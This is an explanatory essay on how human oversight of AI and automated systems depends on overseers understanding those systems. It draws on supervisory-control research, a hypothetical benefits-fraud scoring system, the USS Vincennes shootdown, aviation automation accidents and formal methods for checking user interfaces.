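# Loss of understanding of how AI systems work, and its effect on human oversight

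## What human oversight of an AI system involves

Human oversight of an AI system means that an authorized person, the overseer, monitors the system, judges its outputs and intervenes when needed. The usual reason for oversight is that AI systems make errors or treat people unfairly in ways that technical safeguards miss. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for uses it classes as high-risk.

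An overseer deals with a whole human-AI system, which *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) breaks down into a task, the AI system that performs or assists with it, any people who work with that AI system, and the organisation's rules and procedures. In an imaginary benefits office that uses AI to look for fraud, the AI system gives every claim a score between 0 and 100 and flags those that score above 70. A caseworker reads the flagged claims and decides whether to pay, refuse or investigate. The office sets the deadlines and the rules on when a payment may stop. The caseworker is both a user of the system and its overseer, which is common.

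### The supervisor's five tasks

Much of the vocabulary of oversight comes from work on remotely controlled undersea vehicles in the 1970s. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied what was left for the human operator once a computer handled part of the job. The name for what was left is supervisory control. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, explain it by analogy with managing staff: a manager gives general directives, the staff turn them into detailed actions, and the staff then boil down the results into a summary for the manager. A computer can stand in for the staff. The human supervisor's work then runs through five tasks:

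- Planning, which means deciding what the computer should do and when it should stop. In the benefits office, someone decides to score housing claims and leave disability claims alone.
- Instructing, or putting the plan into the computer. Someone sets the flagging score at 70.
- Monitoring the automatic operation to see whether it is satisfactory, with small adjustments along the way.
- Intervening, which means breaking into the automatic process to stop a task, start another or handle an emergency. A caseworker releases a payment that the system has held back.
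- Learning from experience what better planning needs. After a year the office finds that nearly all the students it investigated were honest, and it changes its plan.

These tasks happen on different timescales. Monitoring and adjusting follow each other closely, an intervention leads to new instructions somewhat later, and lessons reach planning only after a long delay. In an office, different people may also do these tasks, and the caseworker who monitors the system may never have met the person who did the planning.

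How much a supervisor needs to know varies widely. In the simplest case in the 1984 report, a lift operator sees a passenger coming and presses the button that reopens the doors, which takes almost no knowledge of the lift. With a complex, partly autonomous system, Sheridan and Hennessy argue, the supervisor cannot be aware of everything that happens, and might be unable to weigh all the relevant factors even with all the information. The supervisor also sees the process, and acts on it, only through the computer, so most of the evidence about the machine comes from the machine itself. Sheridan and Hennessy therefore wanted the computer to present only the information needed for a decision, in the most understandable form, and to draw attention to conditions such as failures.

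### Approving each action, or watching with the power to stop

A level of automation is the amount of control that a machine has over a given task. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, distinguished ten. Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024), in *Human control of AI systems*, reproduce the list, and four of its entries give the range:

- At level 3 the computer suggests an option, which the human need not follow.
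- At level 5 it selects an action and carries it out if the human approves.
- At level 6 it selects an action and informs the human in plenty of time to stop it.
- At level 10 it decides whether to do the job, does it, and decides whether to tell anyone.

Moving from level 5 to level 6 changes what happens when the overseer does nothing. At level 5, the benefits system suspends a payment only if a caseworker approves. At level 6, it suspends the payment at midnight unless a caseworker objects, so if the caseworker is off sick, every proposed suspension goes ahead instead of waiting. The power to stop a system only works if the overseer notices what needs stopping, and people who only watch an automated process (people "out of the loop") tend to be slow to notice its failures and deal with them.

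The scale has had a mixed reception. Tsamados and colleagues say there is no proper guidance on applying it to different settings, and report that Sheridan meant it as a way to think about machines and human roles, not as a guideline. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) records a harsher objection, that such scales lack a scientific basis and treat humans and machines as interchangeable. It also records the reply of two human-factors researchers, David Kaber and Mica Endsley, that the levels give "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning and can change while a system is running. This seems right as a defence of the vocabulary, but a level describes one function at one time, so a single label for a whole product can mislead. The benefits system, for example, might score claims with no human involvement and still need human approval for every suspension.

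*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels for AI agents, which are systems that take actions such as editing files or shopping online. The levels are named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting agents by risk, uses the same five. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential. An observer can read the activity logs but can intervene only with an emergency off-switch. Feng and colleagues argue that the level is a design decision, separate from the agent's capability, since a developer can make even a very capable agent ask before each step. They worry that approvers will lose interest and approve everything. They also concede that when the material is too complex for the user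 to understand, involving the user may introduce errors that the agent alone would have avoided. This is a problem for anyone who relies on a human veto, because the value of the veto then depends on what the human understands.

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes the same loss of interest among the company's own users, who sometimes tune out approval requests when a task takes dozens of actions. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, therefore offers a setting in which the user approves a whole plan at the start and can still interrupt later. CFA UK, a body for investment professionals, summarises a 2026 Anthropic study in which new users let Claude Code run with every action approved automatically in roughly 20% of sessions. The share rose to over 40% as users gained experience. Experienced users also interrupted more often, so, at least in programming, they were still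 paying attention but had moved from approving actions to watching them. The figures don't show whether they interrupted at the right moments.

### Functions, parameters, modes and mental models

A caseworker in the benefits office can learn in a minute how to read a flag, but understanding the system that produces the flags takes longer. Four terms help describe what that understanding involves.

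A function is something the system does under given conditions, whether or not its user knows about it. Flagging high scores is a function that everyone in the office knows about. If the system also raises the score of anyone who has moved house twice in a year, that is a function too, even if nobody has noticed.

People use the word "parameter" for both settings and learned weights, which are values that shape a system's behaviour. The flagging threshold of 70 is a setting. Someone chose it, and anyone can foresee roughly what changing it would do. Raising it to 80, for example, can only shorten the list of flagged claims. The scores come from learned weights, which are numbers that a computer adjusted during training on past claims until fraudulent claims tended to score high. A manager can know the threshold without knowing why one claim scores 40 and another 90. When an overseer "adjusts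 the parameters", this nearly always means changing the settings, because changing the weights requires developers to retrain the model.

A mode is a state of a system in which the same input has a different effect than in other states. For example, the office might switch the system from advice to automatic suspension when it is short of staff. If a claim scores 75, the system adds it to a caseworker's queue in advice mode, but stops the payment immediately in automatic suspension mode.

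A mental model is a person's internal picture of how a system works, which they use to predict and explain its behaviour. The caseworker may believe that a high score means a mismatch between declared income and tax records. If the score actually rises with changes of address, she will search the wrong documents, find nothing, and either clear a fraudster or suspect an honest claimant of hiding something. Sheridan and Hennessy considered the ability to predict an action's consequences fundamental to control, and expected much of that ability to come from the operator's mental model.

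### When oversight is effective

Having an overseer in place does not settle whether the oversight works. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be the reduction of risk, and ask what a person needs in order to serve that purpose. They name four conditions, and count an overseer as effective if and only if all four hold:

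- Causal power is the power to make a relevant change to the system or its effects. An overseer with a broken stop button lacks it, and so does one whose objections go unread.
- Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the decision situation. It covers what the system is doing and what state it is in, the risks, the available interventions and what each of them would lead to.
- Self-control is the ability to decide on a course of action and follow through. If watching a fleet of driverless vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind must wander, that person does not have it.
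- Fitting intentions means that the overseer wants to reduce the risks and gives other people's interests suitable weight. A racist who oversees university admissions and overwrites the high rankings of applicants of colour may meet the first three conditions, and is still no safeguard.

When people no longer understand how an AI system works, the second condition fails, though the other three can still hold. The benefits caseworker may have full authority to release payments, be well rested and want to be fair, and still be unable to tell which of the forty flags on her desk are wrong.

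Epistemic access may also be the easiest of the four to damage. Sterz and colleagues discuss sixteen factors that help or hinder overseers, including training, explanations of outputs, exhaustion and time pressure. They connect fourteen of these to epistemic access and only five to causal power. They drew these connections by reasoning rather than measurement, and they say that parts of their reasoning need considerable empirical research.

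Sterz and colleagues count an overseer's knowledge as "sufficient" if it is enough to achieve the relevant objectives, even if the overseer is ignorant of a good deal. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, deliberately keep the wording vague so that it fits many contexts, and leave open how much knowledge is enough in any one of them. That is reasonable for a definition that has to cover both factory robots and admissions software, but it leaves the benefits office with the hard practical question of whether the caseworker must know something about the weights, the main reasons behind each score, or only the kinds of claim on which the scores tend to be wrong.

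The 2026 framework of Gaube and colleagues turns these conditions into a procedure. Overseers monitor the system, assess the risk, decide and intervene, then monitor again to see what the intervention did. The framework also divides the work into at least three layers. In the benefits office, a caseworker who corrects a single flag is doing real-time oversight, an analyst who studies a year of flags and has the model retrained is doing systemic oversight, and an officer who enforces the legal requirements is doing compliance oversight. No one person then needs all the knowledge, provided that the analyst's findings reach the caseworker.

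The two accounts also differ on what counts as success. Sterz and colleagues look at the state of the overseer, while Gaube and colleagues call oversight effective to the extent that it makes harms less likely and less severe. An office could in principle check the second test against its records, but the first is more useful for working out why the records look bad. Neither paper measures whether oversight that follows its advice prevents more harm. Gaube and colleagues did try out their planning template on four cases (hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis). In the hiring case, it exposed a risk that it would be unclear how responsibility was divided between two designated overseers, before anyone had relied on the arrangement.

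Gaube and colleagues' account matches the four conditions of Sterz and colleagues closely but unevenly. Gaube and colleagues tie intervention to causal power, and ask whether the overseer is able to act and whether an intervention is feasible. They treat willingness as one part of being able to act, whereas Sterz and colleagues would put it under fitting intentions. Self-control has no heading of its own. Gaube and colleagues cover epistemic access in the most detail, under monitoring, and split it into three requirements: the relevant information has to be available, and the overseer has to detect it and interpret it correctly.

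A caseworker can easily see a score of 83 on her screen, but to interpret it she has to know what raises a score and when scores are likely to be wrong. Gaube and colleagues recommend training, good records and explanatory tools to help with interpretation, but warn that explanations and transparency do not guarantee that anyone understands the system.

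## Losing track of the situation and losing understanding of the system

A caseworker may mishandle a flagged claim because she lacks situation awareness, meaning she does not know what is going on. Perhaps the office has switched the system from asking for approval to suspending payments by itself, and nobody told her. She may also know what is going on but lack system understanding, for example if she does not know what makes a claim's score go up. Either gap can produce the same wrong decision, so an office can easily mistake one for the other and pay for the wrong remedy.

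### Perceiving, comprehending and projecting

Mica Endsley's 1988 definition of situation awareness, which the National Academies use, has three levels. Suppose the benefits system suspends every flagged payment at midnight unless a caseworker objects.

- Perception (level 1) means noticing the relevant facts. The caseworker sees that her queue holds 240 flags, when it normally holds forty.
- Comprehension (level 2) means grasping what the facts mean for her goals. She works out that the extra 200 flags all come from one housing estate, and that each of them will stop somebody's rent money.
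- Projection (level 3) means foreseeing what comes next. She expects 200 households to miss their rent unless somebody acts before midnight.

This knowledge goes out of date quickly. After an hour's lunch, the caseworker has to rebuild some of it. Her understanding of the system changes much more slowly, because it builds up over months of training and use. The National Academies make a similar distinction between situation models, which people must keep updating, and mental models, which are more static and general. A caseworker who returns from two weeks' holiday still understands the system, but she has to read through the queue to learn the current situation. A temp who has watched the screen all morning may know what is happening without understanding how the system works.

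Some critics call the idea of situation awareness circular because investigators infer from an operator's bad response that he lost awareness, then use the loss of awareness to explain the response. The National Academies cite a meta-analysis by Endsley that found 47 studies in which awareness predicted performance. Critics reply that her analysis counted only statistically significant positive correlations, which makes a positive result almost certain. Researchers can avoid this circularity by measuring awareness separately from the outcome, for example by stopping people mid-task and asking them what is happening.

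### Four combinations

The 200 extra flags appeared because the council renumbered the houses on the estate. Its records show each renumbering as two moves, which is enough to raise a tenant's score. The outcome depends on what the caseworker knows.

- **Awareness and understanding.** She sees the jump in flags, knows that moves raise scores, and checks the address records. She finds the renumbering and objects to all 200 suspensions before midnight.
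- **Understanding without awareness.** She knows perfectly well that moves raise scores, but she spends the afternoon on appeals and never opens the queue. The suspensions go through.
- **Awareness without understanding.** She sees the flags, the estate and the deadline. Since she believes that high scores mean undeclared income, she concludes that she has found a fraud ring, lets the suspensions stand and sends investigators.
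- **Neither.** She learns of the problem from angry phone calls the next day, and cannot tell the callers what went wrong.

The caseworker who suspects a fraud ring is probably the hardest to help, because she has no sign that she needs help. Every fact on her screen is correct, and her explanation fits all of them. The caseworker who missed the queue, by contrast, will discover her mistake by the next morning.

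Better displays and more attention restore awareness of the situation. An alarm when the queue doubles, a count of flags by area or a lighter load of appeals would have helped the caseworker who never opened the queue. None of these would help the one who suspects a fraud ring, since she already has that information. She needs to learn how the system works, ideally by practising on cases it scores wrongly because of changes of address. Such training wouldn't help a caseworker who isn't looking at the queue. A screen that gives the reasons behind each score helps a little with both problems, because it shows a current fact ("two moves this year") from which an attentive caseworker may eventually learn how the system scores cases.

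Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, arrive at a similar division for weapons. They catalogued the automated features of 28 air defence systems and studied the shooting down of three airliners, along with friendly-fire incidents involving the American Patriot system. A human has meaningful control over a particular targeting decision, they argue, only under three conditions:

- functional understanding of how the targeting system operates and makes its decisions, including its known weaknesses;
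- sufficient understanding of the situation;
- the capacity to scrutinise the machine's targeting decisions instead of over-trusting them.

The operator must also be able to abort the attack. Bode and Watts want international law to treat the three conditions as hard limits on the development of autonomous weapons. They warn that even stringent training will not always ensure that the conditions are met.

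Bode and Watts's condition about scrutiny brings in time pressure, which the benefits example has so far left out. An operator can understand both the system and the situation but have only ten seconds to decide. A caseworker with 240 flags to review in one afternoon has a milder version of the same problem. The argument's weakness is that Bode and Watts examine engagements that ended in disaster, so they cannot say how often operators who lacked one of the conditions still decided correctly.

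### The USS Vincennes and the renumbered airliner

One of these disasters shows how a gap in understanding of a system can lead people to believe false things about their situation. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The crew mistook the airliner, which was climbing normally on its way to Dubai, for an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship.

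The ship's Aegis combat system tracks aircraft by radar and controls missiles. The crew supervised it in the way Sheridan described, seeing most of the outside world through the computer, although the system was not AI in today's sense. They were also fighting a gun battle with Iranian boats. The captain, Will Rogers, had about three minutes and forty seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

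Rogers later described a mix-up over track numbers, the four-digit labels that let several ships refer to the same radar contact. In his account it went as follows:

1. The Vincennes detected the airliner soon after take-off, and Aegis labelled it 4474.
2. A nearby frigate, USS Sides, detected the same aircraft and reported it over the ships' data link as 4131.
3. Aegis matched the two tracks, kept 4131 for the airliner and released 4474. It did this automatically and gave the crew no alert.
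4. Another American ship happened to give the number 4474 to a navy jet far away over the Gulf of Oman. The data link then brought that track into the Vincennes's system.
5. When the airliner was about 20 nautical miles away, Rogers asked what 4474 was doing. An operator typed in the number and read off the jet's data: descending, at roughly 450 knots.

Cox (2018) accepts the mix-up in *The Fog of War*, a US Navy history, but writes that the Aegis computer itself reassigned the number. In either version, Rogers asked a sensible question and got an accurate answer about the wrong aircraft. Strictly speaking, he lacked a piece of current information, which was that the number had changed. But nothing on the display prompted him to ask about that. Only someone aware that Aegis could renumber a track would have thought to check.

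Some of this is in dispute. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) confirmed from the ship's data tapes that an operator called up 4474 for five seconds, which brought up an aircraft 110 miles away, at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. The investigators still concluded that no "track crossover" had occurred, because no two aircraft had carried the number 4131 at once. That seems to rule out a different mistake from the one Rogers describes, since he asked about 4474.

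They also thought the false reports of descent arose partly because crew members under stress had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack they expected. One officer may also have read out the aircraft's range, which his listeners mistook for its altitude. They estimated that Rogers received correct altitudes until the airliner was about 15 miles away. One crew member recalled noticing the new number while the aircraft was still more than 30 miles off, so someone in the room may have known about it without the captain being told.

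David Evans argues in a 1993 case study for the U.S. Naval Institute that the mix-up cannot explain Rogers's initial decision. Before the number 4474 reappeared, Rogers had already announced that he would shoot at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. This seems right, but the mix-up could still have had a smaller effect. Rogers held his fire until the aircraft was roughly ten miles away, and a report that it was descending could have removed his last doubts.

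The evidence is firmer for an error with another function, which reads aircraft transponders. A transponder answers a radio query with a code, and some codes are for military aircraft only. Flight 655 had left from Bandar Abbas, an airport the Iranian air force also used. According to the US Department of Defense investigators, the ship's identification supervisor selected the airliner on his screen at take-off and left it selected for almost 90 seconds. The marker on the screen followed the aircraft, but the zone from which the equipment read transponder replies stayed over the airport until somebody moved it by hand. A military aircraft on the ground there probably answered the query. The supervisor attributed its code to the airliner and announced a possible F-14.

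This one error involves all three of Endsley's levels. The supervisor perceived a real signal, misunderstood whose it was, and so helped lead the whole team to expect an attack. A clearer display of the same code would only have made him more confident in his mistake. The investigators recommended looking for a way to make the zone follow the selected aircraft, which is how a hurried operator assumes it works. They also recommended reviewing how the navy trained operators in the equipment's different settings, since training would correct that assumption.

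It is also uncertain how much the false identification mattered, so it would be wrong to blame the 290 deaths on two obscure functions. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued in his endorsement of the investigation that the false identification was not a critical error, because the crew would still have treated the contact as "unidentified assumed hostile" without it. The captain of the Sides, David Carlson, told the investigators that the available information, properly processed, could have prevented the shooting. Carlson and others blamed Rogers's aggressiveness in pursuing the gunboats, which created much of the time pressure.

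Accounts of how well the crew understood Aegis also conflict. A reference article from EBSCO describes many of the crew as less proficient than they should have been, and describes an officer who stuck Post-it notes on the radar screen instead of using the system. However, that officer was handling the surface battle, and US Department of Defense investigators judged the crew adequately trained.

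### Whether the two losses can be separated

One objection to this distinction is that comprehension and projection already require a mental model. The caseworker cannot grasp what 200 flags mean, or predict what the system will do with them, without some idea of how it works. In Endsley's own theory, people use mental models to combine separate facts and to project what will happen. A "loss of awareness" at level 2 or 3 might therefore just be a loss of understanding.

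The objection is right that keeping track of the situation depends on understanding the system. Only perception can be clearly separated from that understanding, and even there a mental model guides where people look. A low score on a test of comprehension therefore doesn't show whether a person has lost track of the situation or doesn't understand the system. She may also misunderstand something other than the system. Bode and Watts point out that the Vincennes team gave weight to the airliner's silence when the ship radioed its warnings, although a civilian pilot might also fail to reply. The team had a gap in its knowledge of air traffic that lessons about Aegis would not have filled.

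Still, awareness and understanding are distinct, even if one depends on the other. Rogers could have understood automatic renumbering and still missed that it had just happened. With understanding, he would have known to ask whether the number had changed, but he would have needed awareness to answer. One practical test is to give the person every current fact and enough time to read it, and see whether the mistake goes away. If it does, awareness was the problem. If she still expects the system to do something it won't do, her mental model is wrong. An office can also test understanding without a live situation, by asking what would happen to the score if an imaginary claimant moved house twice.

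The line between the two does move. The National Academies observe that the roles and modes of people and machines used to be fairly fixed, so they were part of the stable mental model. When humans and AI systems pass tasks back and forth during the work, people have to keep track of these things from moment to moment. In the benefits office, a caseworker might learn in her first week that a human approves every suspension, and rely on it from then on. If the office changes the arrangement whenever it is short of staff, she has to check every morning whether a human is still approving suspensions.

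### Evidence from experiments and accidents

Most of the experimental evidence concerns awareness. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people a navigation task and an expert system, a program that applies stored expert knowledge, to help with it. They varied how much control each person kept, then made the system fail. Participants made decisions more slowly after the failure, and this slowdown was associated with low situation awareness. The amount of awareness they lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from actively working on the problem to passively receiving information about it. This can happen to someone who fully understands the system, so the experiment supports treating loss of awareness as a separate problem from loss of understanding.

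Most studies find that awareness falls as automation increases. But when Endsley and David Kaber tested a range of automation levels in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), awareness rose at the higher levels. Endsley's explanation is that automation frees attention, which people can at first use to take in more information. The benefit disappears once they have a second task, and over time their attention drifts elsewhere anyway.

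Accident records give a rough idea of how often each kind of loss matters. Gawron (2019), in *Automation in Aviation*, lists 26 aircraft accidents and incidents in which automation played a part. In 2024 Endsley sorted them by the kind of trouble the crew had, allowing a case to count more than once:

| Trouble | Share of the 26 cases | Closest kind of loss |
|---|---|---|
| Being out of the loop, with reduced situation awareness | 58% | Awareness |
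| Difficulty in directing the automation | 36% | Either, or poor controls |
| Confusion about what the automation was doing | 27% | Understanding |

The interpretation in the right-hand column is not Endsley's. Her categories describe what crews experienced, and a crew may be confused about the automation because they never learned a function or because they missed a change on the display. She also found highly complex automation logic, which did not perform as expected or as the situation required, in 61% of the cases. This suggests that complexity also contributed to some of the awareness problems.

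A 1995 crash near Cali, Colombia, shows how the two losses can combine. Air traffic control had offered the crew a direct approach and asked them to report over a radio beacon. By the time the crew entered the beacon into the flight computer, the aircraft had already passed it, so the autopilot began turning back towards it. The crew, who had lost track of where they were, intervened, but the changes of course had put them on a path into a mountain.

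The percentages should be read with caution, since 24 of the 26 cases date from before 1997. Reviewers also picked the cases because automation was involved, and did not count the flights on which crews were just as confused but landed safely. Gawron quotes a larger review by the US Federal Aviation Administration, which found incorrect settings in 28% of reports, improper use of systems in 15% and lack of mode awareness in only 6%. Its reviewers gave poor understanding as a possible cause of the first two problems, and inadequate knowledge of aircraft systems as a factor in the third. They suspected that the 6% was too low, since pilots can hardly report what they were not aware of. The same bias presumably affects any survey that asks overseers what they don't understand.

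The human-factors researchers Gyrd Skraaning and Greg Jamieson dispute how far the out-of-the-loop findings apply to real work. They had eight teams of experienced nuclear plant operators each work through four scenarios in a realistic simulator. The level of automation for the team's checklist changed each time, and a valve failed in every scenario. Higher automation did not produce the expected loss of performance. The researchers concluded that an effect familiar from simple laboratory tasks may not extend to skilled crews in complex settings.

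Endsley's reply attacks the study on several fronts:

- Eight measurements for each level of automation are too few to detect a difference.
- After the first faulty valve, the operators probably expected another.
- The researchers measured awareness with an unvalidated questionnaire at the end of each scenario, when the teams might already have worked out what was wrong.
- Working through a checklist, with no competing task, is the kind of work in which people are least likely to drift out of the loop.

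She adds that the effect is probabilistic, so its absence from a few studies does not refute it. She also says that experienced crews do have such accidents outside the laboratory.

The criticisms of the study's size and questionnaire are convincing, so its result should not reassure anyone much, but the criticisms don't turn it into evidence for the other side. Some of the studies Endsley counts in her favour are also tiny and show only trends short of statistical significance. Her list of accidents leaves out uneventful flights, so it can't be used to estimate how much automation raises the risk. She is also defending a theory that is largely her own. The laboratory effect looks solid, but its size among experienced operators with good displays is still uncertain.

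Skraaning and Jamieson sort automation failures into 13 categories, and list inadequate training under human and organisational slips. Endsley objects that an operator's wrong mental model can just as easily result from automation that is too complex and opaque, and that their list does not seem to count complex logic as a design failure. An organisation that attributes every misunderstanding to operator error will keep retraining people to use a system that it should simplify.

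### Automation bias, complacency and loss of skill

Three other problems often occur in the same accidents. One is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence. A caseworker shows automation bias if she has the correct tax records, sees that they clear the claimant, and still refuses the claim because the score is 90. She may know exactly what is happening, and even why the score is wrong, but still give it too much weight.

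The Vincennes case shows that people can also make the opposite mistake. The Aegis data showed the airliner climbing the whole time, and the US Department of Defense investigators thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on those data alone. Some analysts therefore treat the case as one of too little trust in the machine, according to Bode and Watts, who themselves blame the complexity of the interaction between crew and system.

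Aboard the Sides, meanwhile, Carlson had judged the aircraft to be no threat because it was slow, climbing and emitting no radar signals. In the U.S. Naval Institute account, he began to doubt himself when he heard that the Vincennes was going to fire, thinking that Rogers, with an Aegis cruiser and an intelligence team, must know something he didn't. This resembles automation bias, except that Carlson was deferring to a colleague with better equipment and had not seen any output that contradicted his own judgment.

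Complacency means checking too little because the system is usually right. It is a common cause of lost awareness, and it gets worse as systems become more reliable and people trust them more. But a conscientious person can also lose awareness when she has too many screens to watch, and telling her to be more careful would be unfair and wouldn't help.

Loss of manual skill is a separate problem. A pilot may know where the aircraft is and how the autopilot works, and still fly badly by hand after years of relying on the autopilot. Endsley and Kiris name loss of skill and loss of awareness as separate possible reasons why crews struggle to take over when automation fails. The remedy is to practise the task itself, which in the benefits office means assessing some claims from the documents alone, without a score. A caseworker who can no longer do this might notice the 200 strange flags, know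 why the system raised them, and still be unable to tell which of the 200 households are entitled to their money.

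## How added functions and modes outgrow an operator's mental model

A caseworker can lose her understanding of the benefits system without forgetting anything, because the office keeps adding to it. This can happen even if people wrote every rule and the system has no learned weights. Each new setting may be easy to explain by itself, but the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of settings.

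Suppose the system has ten settings that are each either on or off, such as "count changes of address" or "suspend automatically". Each setting doubles the number of possible configurations, so ten settings give 2¹⁰ = 1,024. They also form 10 × 9 ÷ 2 = 45 pairs, and in any pair one setting might alter the effect of the other. If the office then adds ten more settings, there are 1,048,576 configurations and 190 pairs.

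| On/off settings | Configurations | Pairs that may interact | Time to try every configuration, at one a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 45 | About 17 hours |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 190 | About two years, day and night |

These numbers overstate the problem, because most settings in most machines don't affect each other. A car's radio volume, for example, has no effect on its brakes. If all twenty settings were independent, the caseworker could learn twenty facts and work out any of the million configurations from them. But she can't tell from a list of settings which of the 190 pairs interact.

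For example, one setting might make the system ignore changes of address for students, who move often. Another might make it treat every claimant under 25 as a student when a college is late with its records. Each setting is reasonable on its own, but with both on, the system ignores changes of address for everyone under 25 whenever a college's records are late. Nobody chose this behavior, and a manual that describes each setting separately won't mention it.

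Modes add to what a caseworker must know by changing what the same input does. On a screen with eight buttons and one mode, the caseworker has to know eight effects, but with five modes there may be forty.

### Perrow on parts that combine badly

*Normal Accidents* (1984), by the sociologist Charles Perrow, is the best-known account of how familiar parts produce unforeseen trouble. It describes two properties of dangerous systems. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect each other in unplanned sequences that operators can't see, or can't understand quickly enough. Tight coupling means that the system has little slack, so trouble in one part spreads to others before anyone can stop and think. Perrow expected a system with both properties to have a serious accident sooner or later, however careful its staff were, which is why he called such accidents normal.

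His leading example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators thought it had closed. A gauge elsewhere suggested that the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling. They knew what the valve, the light and the gauge were for, but their training had not prepared them for this combination.

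Pilots can be familiar with two controls and still not understand how they are interacting when the autopilot operates one of them. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2000) describes an Airbus A300-600 that crashed while landing at Nagoya, Japan, in April 1994. The copilot had accidentally engaged the "go-around" mode, in which the autopilot makes the aircraft climb away from the runway. The autopilot raised the nose with the pitch trim, while the pilots continued the landing with the elevator, another control that tilts the aircraft up or down. Pilots use both controls on ordinary flights, but these pilots didn't work out that the trim was opposing them, and they were too close to the ground to have much time to do so. On that version of the aircraft, they also could not override the autopilot by pushing against it. The aircraft pitched up almost to vertical,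 stalled and crashed, killing 264 people.

Coupling is often easier to reduce than complexity. If the benefits office delays each suspension by two days, the interaction between the two student settings is still just as hard to understand, but someone has time to notice its effects before a claimant misses her rent.

A weakness of Perrow's theory is that he gave no agreed way to measure complexity or coupling, so almost any system can look complex and tightly coupled after an accident. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, in *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, similarly observe that unexpected interactions make failures hard to anticipate, but they review methods that give more definite answers. Formal verification proves mathematically whether a model of a system has a desired property. One such property is that the user's simplified picture of the machine never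 misleads her.

### Testing a simplified picture of a machine

Everyone who operates a machine works from a simplified picture of it. Heymann and Degani point out in *On abstractions and simplifications in the design of human-automation interfaces* that a display and manual that included every detail would be unmanageable, so they look for a way to tell safe simplifications from unsafe ones.

They describe a machine as a set of internal states and the events that move it from one state to another. Some events are user actions, such as pressing a button, and others happen automatically. The designers decide which differences between states matter for the user's task. In the benefits office, for instance, the caseworker must know whether a claim is paid, on hold or under investigation. The "user model" is the simplified version of the machine that the display and manual present to her.

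The test is to run the machine and the user model side by side, give both the same events, and examine every pair of states they can reach together. Heymann and Degani look for error states and blocking states. *Toward Automatic Generation of User Interfaces* (Degani and Heymann, 2007) adds augmenting states.

- In an error state, the user model indicates one condition and the machine is in another.
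- In a blocking state, the machine can make a change that the display reports but the user model has no place for.
- In an augmenting state, the user model offers an action that the machine will not carry out.

For example, a benefits system might flag a claim and show it as "On hold". According to the manual, the caseworker can press Release to pay it. After 48 hours, a timer passes the claim to the fraud team, but the screen still shows "On hold". From then on, pressing Release sends the claim to an investigator instead of paying it.

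| Events | What the machine does | What the user model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Flag, then Release | Pays the claim | Pays the claim |
| Flag, 48 hours, then Release | Opens an investigation | Pays the claim |

The second row ends in an error state. The caseworker can't avoid it by watching the screen, because the two internal states look identical. If Release did nothing after 48 hours, she would be in an augmenting state instead. If the screen changed to "Transferred" and her manual had no such status, she would be in a blocking state. The office could fix the original fault by showing who controls the hold, or by making Release always do the same thing.

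It is easy to misjudge which internal states can share a label on a display. In Heymann and Degani's example, a driver uses a lever to change a vehicle's transmission between three speeds (low, medium and high). The transmission also shifts automatically between internal states within each speed, and there are eight of these states in all. Pushing the lever up gives medium speed from the first two low states but high speed from the third, so a driver who sees only "Low" on the display can't tell which speed the lever will give.

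Heymann and Degani test a version of the obvious repair, which is to split "Low" into two labels. They find an error state in which the user model indicates high speed when the transmission is in medium.

Their general rule is that two states can share a label only if they belong to the same condition and no later sequence of events can lead them to different conditions. By this rule, all three low states need their own labels. The lever gives medium speed from the first two but not from the third, and one automatic shift takes the first state to the second and the second to the third. A driver who couldn't tell the first two apart before the shift wouldn't know what the lever would do after it. The two medium states can share a label, and so can the three high states, so the smallest correct model has five states instead of eight.

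The method is convincing within its limits, and it replaces a designer's intuition with an exhaustive check. But the "user model" in the test is the information on the display and in the manual, which may differ from the user's own understanding of the system.

### What pilots failed to predict

The classic studies of users' mental models are Nadine Sarter and David Woods's work on airliners in the early 1990s. They studied the flight management system, a computer that steers the aircraft after pilots enter a route, altitudes and speeds. It has many modes, and it changes some of them without a command from the pilot.

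*Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) reports a survey sent to 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline. Of the 135 who replied, 67% agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45% agreed that there were modes and features they did not understand. Only 15% of the pilots replied, and those with complaints may have been more likely to, so I would not generalise from the percentages. The incidents the pilots described are more informative.

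In one case, air traffic control told a crew to level off at about 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000. The crew complied but left the old cruising altitude in the computer. The aircraft later reached the displayed point for starting its descent but did not descend, and its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots. When the pilots started the descent themselves, the computer made the aircraft descend at 6,000 feet per minute to get back to its planned path. The pilots eventually worked out that the old altitude entry had kept the computer from starting the descent.

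Another 28 reports were about mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. A further 54 were about problems with data entry, largely because the airline was running three slightly different versions of the software. An entry that worked in one version could fail in another, often when the crew was short of time.

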